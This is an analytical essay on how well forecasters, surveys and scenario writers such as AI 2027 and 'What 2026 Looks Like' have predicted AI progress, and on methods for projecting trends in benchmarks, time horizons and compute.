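The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so they had no consistent bias. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly by accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 percent to about 24 percent. People who answered before the announcement were mostly too low and those who answered afterwards were mostly a little too high, so the errors cancelled in the overall median. The later group apparently expected too much further progress after seeing one large jump.

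The benchmarks weren't entirely stable. Epoch AI notes that the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and that a major update in July changed most of the OSWorld tasks. These changes could move a score by several points, but probably not by enough to explain the 20-point miss on Cybench. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

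Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, and the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast would have raised that to about $22 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains less than half of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which even people who expected AI to transform the world soon had not predicted.

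The survey's forecasters also underestimated one risk. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, and it did. But they expected the public to become far more worried about technology than it did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later; the difference was not statistically significant. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead therefore doesn't settle when such machines will arrive, because people who predict the same scores can disagree about what they mean.

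### Forecasts of things other than scores

Benchmarks account for most of the evidence of underestimation. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at a wider set of questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. Prieto found no bias in either direction over the whole set, but the result changed when he separated the categories:

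- Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores.
- They overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of research papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share of the stock market, but chance could explain this.

Prieto warns against reading too much into the other measures. One of them tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and contribute little to training AI. Most questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so we can't tell from them whether forecasters still overestimated AI's economic effects later. The AI Digest result suggests that by 2025 forecasters were underestimating those effects, at least for revenue.

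The forecasts in this tournament were only a little better than chance, meaning a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all plausible values. Metaculus had already analysed all its AI questions and argued that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Metaculus scored 0.207 and objected to critics who treated this as no better than tossing a coin.

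A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions found weak evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Within a year, results on MATH and MMLU had exceeded forecasts.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Most of its questions are still open, but results so far suggest that its experts underestimate progress on benchmarks.

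In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than forecast.

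This is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 hard problems in the test set. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, and five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 raised that total to five. The publishers also replace the problems regularly, and the forecast question counts the highest score reached on any set, so a lucky result on one small set is enough to make the forecast too low.

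The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons is a better test because it uses many more tasks. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest task that a model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Most of the growth expected by December had therefore happened before the survey ended, but METR has not added a later model that would show how far off the panel was.

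The same experts gave an even chance that models would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success by 2030. If the horizon doubled only every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts were therefore either expecting a marked slowdown or repeating the underestimates of earlier years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests how well AI models predict events. In a LEAP survey from early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human superforecasters on it in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Later in 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models had probably matched the superforecasters. But the institute had last collected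 superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate statistically how they would have done since.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, it says that AI models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts, and until it does, this question can't clearly be counted as another underestimate.

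Critics have objected more strongly to a LEAP question about 2030, in which participants chose whether a slow, moderate or rapid progress scenario would best match reality. Even in the slow scenario, AI handled about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and participants had no slower option. One of the researchers replied that someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened.

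A second objection was that the institute had reported a share as a probability. The survey asked what share of panellists would choose each description in 2030, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that 25 percent of her colleagues will choose "rapid" and one who only thinks this is the most likely share would both write 25 percent, so the answers don't reveal a probability. The institute corrected its wording. The scored benchmark questions don't have this problem and are the better evidence.

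### Dates for human-level AI

Newspapers report forecasts of benchmark scores much less often than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, asked researchers who had published at leading conferences when they expected human-level AI. Under the first definition in the table, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under the second, every occupation can be fully automated. The dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

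| Survey | Even chance that machines do every task | Even chance that every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in the first column hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one. Those in the second moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier. The answers for the two definitions are between 69 and 104 years apart, depending on the survey, even though both seem to describe the same achievement, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. The wording therefore changed the forecasts more than all the AI progress between 2016 and 2023 did.

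*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey of some of the people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Metaculus forecasters have recently expected general AI, by the site's own definition, in the early 2030s.

LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, and most panellists must agree that this has happened. The median expert gives this an 80 percent chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Together, these imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the panel's overall median date is later than the widely quoted 2050. LEAP has published only one set of these dates, so there is no earlier set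 to compare them with. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, its panellists did raise their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs more than experts did.

A revised date is weaker evidence of surprise than a scored forecast, because there is no outcome yet to compare it with. If a researcher moves her date from 2060 to 2047, she has changed her mind, but the first date may have been too late or the second may be too early, and nobody will know which for decades.

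Survey forecasts may also have changed because different people answered. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only 45 of the 740 people in the 2022 AI Impacts survey had also taken part in 2016. The field had grown rapidly in between, and newcomers may have joined because they already expected fast progress. To tell whether people changed their minds, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does.

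A forecast date can also move later when nothing surprising happens. If someone thinks human-level AI has a 1.5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, her median estimate is always about 46 years away, so after six uneventful years her date is six years later. By this standard, the AI Impacts respondents did change their forecast between 2016 and 2022, because their expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 while the date stayed almost the same.

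Hinton's reversal is a revised date of this kind. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told an interviewer in 2023 that he had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. These sincere statements are evidence that both scientists were surprised, but neither had made a forecast that anyone could score.

### Scoring the experts' milestones

The AI Impacts surveys also asked when AI would reach narrower milestones, such as winning a particular game or writing a school essay, and these forecasts can be scored. Levermore (2023) checked those from 2016. By his count, the experts had expected nine of the milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21. He then shifted all their predictions to test whether they had been systematically early or late. The score worsened to 0.26 when he made every development take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when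 he made developments come 1.5 times as soon.

If the experts had underestimated progress in all areas, moving their forecasts earlier would have improved their score. Levermore's result is approximate, because he judged the milestones himself and could count only those publicly met. But it fits what Planned Obsolescence found. Games and robotics had advanced more slowly than the experts expected, while language, including programming, had advanced faster, so the errors largely cancelled in the overall count.

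The next survey, in mid-2022, was less accurate on language. Respondents expected AI to take years to write a good high-school history essay, or to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert could. Planned Obsolescence judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The MATH result was already public by the time of the survey, so even a well-publicised surprise had not corrected the profession's expectations.

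### Who underestimated what, and when

The evidence of surprise is strongest for language models between mid-2021 and early 2023. Steinhardt, the machine-learning researchers in the 2022 survey, paid forecasters and a group chosen for its forecasting record all underestimated progress then. Hinton changed his mind about the same kind of system in the same period, so his surprise was typical of informed people.

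The bias then became much smaller among people who followed the field closely. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were about right on the next year's tests, and AI Digest's readers made errors in both directions on the benchmarks for 2025. Broader panels corrected less. The forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters remained too low through 2025, and those of LEAP's experts were probably too low in 2026.

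A further upward correction therefore makes sense for a superforecaster whose forecasts have been too low several times in a row, but not for someone whose last few were right on average. The recent good forecasts also covered only about a year, so someone who predicted 2025 well at the end of 2024 has not yet shown that she can predict 2030.

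## Projecting a five-year trend forward, and how past projections turned out

Hinton's advice was to compare AI five years ago with AI now and project the difference forward. To turn that into a testable forecast, someone has to choose what to measure, which past years to use, what kind of curve to fit, and what would justify abandoning it.

### How the choices change the answer

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Adding the same increase again gives about 24 hours for early 2029. Multiplying by the same ratio again, about 206, gives about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

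The two values come from different editions of METR's data, and METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. The second projection uses the latest value twice, as the starting point and in the ratio, so lowering that value by 20 percent lowers the result by 36 percent. Measurement uncertainty has a much larger effect. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Repeating the ratio from each end of that interval gives about 480 and about 75,000 hours.

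The same series allows a rough test of Hinton's rule from the time he stated it. The best model of 2019 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and GPT-4 reached 3.5 minutes four years later. Adding the same increase again gives about 7 minutes for 2027, while multiplying by the same ratio again gives about 6 hours. Models had already reached 12 hours by early 2026, so both projections were too low, the first by a factor of 100. The test is in hindsight, because METR didn't publish the series until 2025. The measure also probably wouldn't have become popular if it had shown no clear trend.

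The choice of years matters as much as the choice of curve. The table starts from 12 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over five years | Projected time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's series since 2019 | 380-fold | 2.3 working years |
| 4 months | Estimates from mid-2026, including Anthropic's | 33,000-fold | 200 working years |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 in METR's January 2026 table | 1.5 million-fold | 9,000 working years |

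Nobody could test a model on a 9,000-year task, and Planned Obsolescence doubts that time horizon still means much beyond a few weeks of work. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller tasks. If a model can reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, it might make steady progress on a project of any size. Its time horizon would then increase sharply without a matching increase in skill.

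The last choice is when to stop trusting the curve. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs only the trend's age. If an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of a trend that has already lasted T years, the chance that it will last at least Y more is T / (T + Y). A five-year trend therefore has an even chance of lasting another five years. That chance is 58 percent for METR's seven-year-old series and only about 33 percent for the faster growth since 2024. These figures are only a starting point, because people tend to notice trends when they are most striking, not at random moments. Knowing what drives the trend, and whether there is enough of it left, should count for more.

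### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. Image recognition had been improving quickly. The best programs' top five guesses missed the right answer for about 15 percent of ImageNet photographs in 2012 and about 3 percent in 2016.

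Both of Hinton's dates have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, although it also used a lot of AI. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

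That defence is partly fair, since programs did learn to match specialists at some narrow tasks. But his advice was about the profession, and radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. His forecast failed because it went from a measured skill to a whole job, whose future can't be inferred from a curve of error rates. Hinton also expected too little of AI in general, by his own account, even though he expected too much of it in radiology.

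### A five-year story that is now due

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded its predictions for the years up to 2024. The table draws on both.

| Claim in the story | What happened | Verdict |
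|---|---|---|
| 2023: training costs over $100 million, and revenue soon repays it | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion | Right |
| 2024: the largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Grok-2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ | Close |
| 2024: the United States restricts chip exports to China | It did so in late 2022 | Right event, wrong year |
| 2024: new factories ease the chip shortage | The factories were late and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
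| 2024: hype fades as chatbots stop gaining users quickly | Use kept growing | Wrong |
| 2025: running models for longer matters more than enlarging them | Reasoning models and agents took over | Right |
| 2025: training on games such as Diplomacy produces agents | Developers used coding, mathematics and web research | Right about agents, wrong about the method |
| 2026: AI propaganda helps split people into separate internets | There is little sign of it | Mostly wrong |
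| 2026: hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Kokotajlo says billions do | Too low |

The list is impressive for an essay published more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* divides the essay's first three years into 35 predictions. According to its yearly counts, 19 were completely right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical predictions were more accurate than social ones, and the essay's errors about AI capabilities tended to be underestimates.

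The grades are rough because the evaluator spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. The two assessments differ on the prediction that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* lists it among the most impressive predictions, whereas Collier says some bigger models did appear. The verdicts on 2025 and 2026 come mainly from a conversation with Kokotajlo himself. People also chose to grade this essay because it had done well, and nobody has collected the stories from 2021 that turned out badly.

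Only part of the essay was extrapolation in Hinton's sense. Kokotajlo took the growth of models from work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and others and extended it. He predicted the sequence of products by asking what developers could obviously do next with a program that predicts text. They could train it to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself before answering, then to divide work among several copies. A line fitted to 2021 test scores would not have predicted any of these steps. He thinks he was somewhat lucky to get the years right.

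### Forecasts built on scale

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in a 2020 essay, "The Scaling Hypothesis", that networks would keep gaining abilities as developers enlarged them and trained them on more data. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) judged that this trend had continued and made forecasts for 2023 and 2024. Gwern later added notes on how some of those forecasts had turned out.

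He correctly predicted that letting models reason in writing would bring further large gains, and that somebody would soon build good music generators. His most important mistake, he says, was expecting the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. OpenAI released ChatGPT half a year after his forecast, and its competitors hurried to follow. Other forecasts remain unproven, including that larger image models would no longer be fooled by pictures altered for that purpose.

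Gwern also predicted, based on the Chinchilla results, that dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token, would stop growing in parameter count. Outsiders can't fully check this because leading companies have since stopped publishing the sizes of their models. He projected progress from scale while expecting parameter count, one of its main inputs, to stop growing. Simply extending past model sizes forward would have missed this. He also listed events that could end the trend, including a loss of investment and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

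In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more explicit version of Hinton's argument in his essay "Situational Awareness". He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a clever high-school student. To explain the difference, he estimated the growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He estimated that it had grown by 4.5 to 6 factors of ten between the two models and would grow by another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. He argued that a second jump of similar size could produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher.

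This improves on the original rule because it projects the causes of progress as well as the result. Its weak point is the assumption that equal multiples of effective compute bring equal jumps in ability. Neither loss nor benchmark scores improve in equal steps, and we can't use school ages to check whether two jumps are equal.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, two as open, and two as too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, his prediction that freely available models would fall behind and fade. The central date in his forecast is more than a year away, so the scorecard is only a progress report.

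Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the 2021 forecasting contest, looked further ahead in a 2023 essay, "What will GPT-2030 look like?" He based his forecast on scaling laws, estimates of future compute and data, the rate of improvement on benchmarks, and the speed at which models run. He expected a system that would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics and would work about five times as fast as a person. He estimated that the company that trained it could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work (range 0.4 million to 10 million) in 2.4 months.

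It is too early to judge Steinhardt's essay, but AI has progressed faster in mathematics than many people expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a program could check. The estimate of 1.8 million years is a projection of how much computation will be available, and Steinhardt had to forecast separately whether the copies would have the skills to do useful work with it.

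### AI 2027 and its changing dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They drew on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and war games. They later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that the quantities it had forecast were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

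| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best SWE-bench score had been 72 percent at the time of the forecast, so it rose by only a fifth of the expected amount. Time horizons at 80 percent success grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the chart published with the scenario, which contained an error.

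The figure of 65 percent also depends on giving each category equal weight. The average over individual predictions was 75 percent, and the median was 84. They chose to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute. That choice is reasonable, but it lengthens a 21-month wait to 32 months, while the median would lengthen it only to 25. They calculated that at 65 percent of the pace, the events the story sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

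*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed the dates only slightly, but METR's study of Anthropic changed them a great deal. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4 percent chance.

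Within a year, the same forecasters judged progress to be well behind their scenario and then ahead of it. The judgment changed partly because the two grades measured different things. The first covered benchmarks, money and compute across the industry, and the second covered research at one company. Their early-2026 correction assumed the pace of progress would stay roughly proportional to the scenario's. That was reasonable given the evidence, but it left too little room for AI to start speeding up its own development.

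### Has extrapolation beaten judgement?

Much of the case for extrapolation rests on the weak record of the alternatives. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, did no better overall than trend lines. Using a trend line at least keeps a forecaster from assuming that progress will stop because the next stage sounds strange.

For a January 2026 forecast of AI time horizons, the long-run trend was a better guide than an expectation of little change, but the recent trend was better still. Planned Obsolescence calculated that the doubling rate since 2019 implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The writer suspected that progress had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, the writer thought that more than 100 hours by December was likely, if anyone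 could measure it.

The same blog forecast ten tasks in pairs, giving the easier task in each pair about an 80 percent chance of being done by the end of 2026 and the harder one about 20 percent. By mid-August, models had done two of the easier tasks, completing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest olympiad problem, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. They had not organised a wedding or made a film good enough for a festival. Planned Obsolescence concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. The count alone is weak evidence for this, because a good forecaster would expect about three of the five easier tasks to be done with four and a half months left. The evidence that progress was faster than predicted comes mainly from mathematics.

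Collier, who describes herself as a moderate by instinct, concedes that people with extreme expectations of AI have had a better record so far. Kokotajlo agrees but names some who expected too much, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had expected human-level AI by now. A forecast that is too early is clearly wrong once its date passes, while a forecast of 2060 can be wrong for decades before anyone can tell. Comparing only the people who are still well known therefore doesn't show which group judged better.

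### S-shaped curves

Growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling can look exponential for a long time. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with one that follows

y = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))

where t is the number of years and 1,000 is the ceiling.

| Year | Exponential growth | S-shaped growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

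After five years the two differ by 3 percent, far less than the error in most measures of AI. After ten they differ by a factor of two, and after fifteen by a factor of 34. Five years of data therefore can't reveal a ceiling that is still far above the present level.

People who expect progress to continue reply that a new method can start producing gains before gains from the old one level off. Epoch AI's index offers some evidence for this, since models that reason at length have improved more than twice as fast as those that don't. Several S-shaped curves in succession can look like one straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the trend continues this way only if researchers keep finding new methods in time. Forecasters need a reason for either prediction, whether they expect progress to level off within the next five years or a new method to sustain it.

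### Inputs that cannot keep growing

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, developers use four times as much compute each year, and the price of an operation falls by 30 percent a year. The cost of a run then grows 2.8-fold a year and reaches about $170 billion after five years. Another five years at that rate would bring it to about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. So the trend in compute must slow at some point, like the trend in new human text.

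The limit may still lie beyond a five-year forecast. In 2024 Epoch AI looked at power, chips, data and the delays inside very large computers, and estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would be feasible by 2030. Even if such a run is feasible, companies may decide not to pay for it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though METR was not confident in this conclusion.

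Forecasters can be right about spending and hardware and still be wrong about AI progress. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on two earlier models, by Cotra and by Tom Davidson. Both were close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and according to the retrospective the real figure was 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study, which found a clear trend in image recognition, the wrong field for her forecast.

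### Measures that miss real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do on the job. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates made by converting index scores into METR's time horizons were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

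Some of the 33-fold gap was to be expected, because a specialist who knows the work may finish it up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months, without changing its slope. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's measured task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the benchmark trend is the wrong one to project for real work.

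One possible reply is that employees who find that a model handles easy tasks well may start giving it harder ones, so its success rate would understate its improvement. This could explain the gap if tasks of the same length became harder, but task length alone can't show whether they did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are rising fast but becoming harder to measure, so better tests may not settle the dispute soon. For now, forecasters should give Naam's data considerable weight when predicting jobs or economic output, but need not when predicting test scores.

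### Reasoning from resources

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson used a method very close to Hinton's rule. He asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, extended their answers, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses this example to argue that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. When AI can't do a task at all, forecasters have hardly any current performance to extrapolate from.

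Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20 percent of tasks that language models might affect, multiplied it by the 23 percent of those that would be worth automating, and then multiplied by the savings on each. Erdil accepts the result for a technology that is only a better version of current language models. He objects that systems ten years from now will probably do many things that current ones cannot, just as the systems of 2025 could write programs and answer questions, abilities that hardly featured in discussions of AI in 2016.

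He proposes starting from the human brain, which shows that certain resources are enough for any mental task a person can do. He lists four: about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run, about 10²⁴ operations to train over 30 years of life, as much experience as a person gets, and a good enough learning algorithm. Developers already have the first three for most tasks, so the missing resource is the algorithm.

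To estimate when they might find it, Erdil treats evolution as a search that used at most 10⁴⁵ operations. He assumes that developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ and will multiply their total by about 1,000 by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, 15 factors of ten remain before the limit, and developers would cover three of them by 2030. If each is equally likely to bring success, the chance of success by then is 20 percent. He halves this to 10 percent to allow for possible errors in the model, but argues that the true chance is significantly higher because extra training compute can make up for a worse algorithm.

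The argument explains why a long record of failure at some task is weak evidence that failure will continue. Its numbers are much less reliable. If the search needed at most 10⁴⁰ operations, for example, the result would rise from 20 percent to 30. The calculation also depends on computation being a good measure of progress in finding algorithms. Hinton's rule therefore works best for skills that researchers can already score, and Erdil's method works best for skills that have not yet appeared.

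### Projections from late 2026

The newest projections are mostly about automating AI research, because that would change the pace of everything else. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as a system good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without AI. They used several methods to estimate when such a system would arrive, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

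| What they extended | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Models' judgement in choosing research, at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| How much faster employees say AI lets them work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speedup from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

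All five dates fall within about a year and a half, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic, and METR's study influenced the forecasters' final view more than any other source. The factor of 1.7 combines METR's 1.9-fold acceleration with its guess that AI caused some 80 percent of the increase. METR's wider range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3, which would put the AI-driven factor between about 1.2 and 2.6.

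The comparison also depends on the years before the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look faster than they were. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't settle how much AI contributed. Outsiders can't fully compare the two explanations because of redactions in METR's report.

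Suppose a milestone was four years away at the old pace. It would take 3.1 years at 1.3 times that pace, 2.1 years at 1.9 times, and 1.3 years at 3 times. It would also take 1.3 years if the pace started at 1.9 times the old one and doubled every year. Changing either the estimate of the current pace or the guess about whether it will keep rising can therefore move the projected date by a year or more.

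In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes this point about small changes in acceleration and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He wants plans that would work whether it arrived in 2027 or much later.
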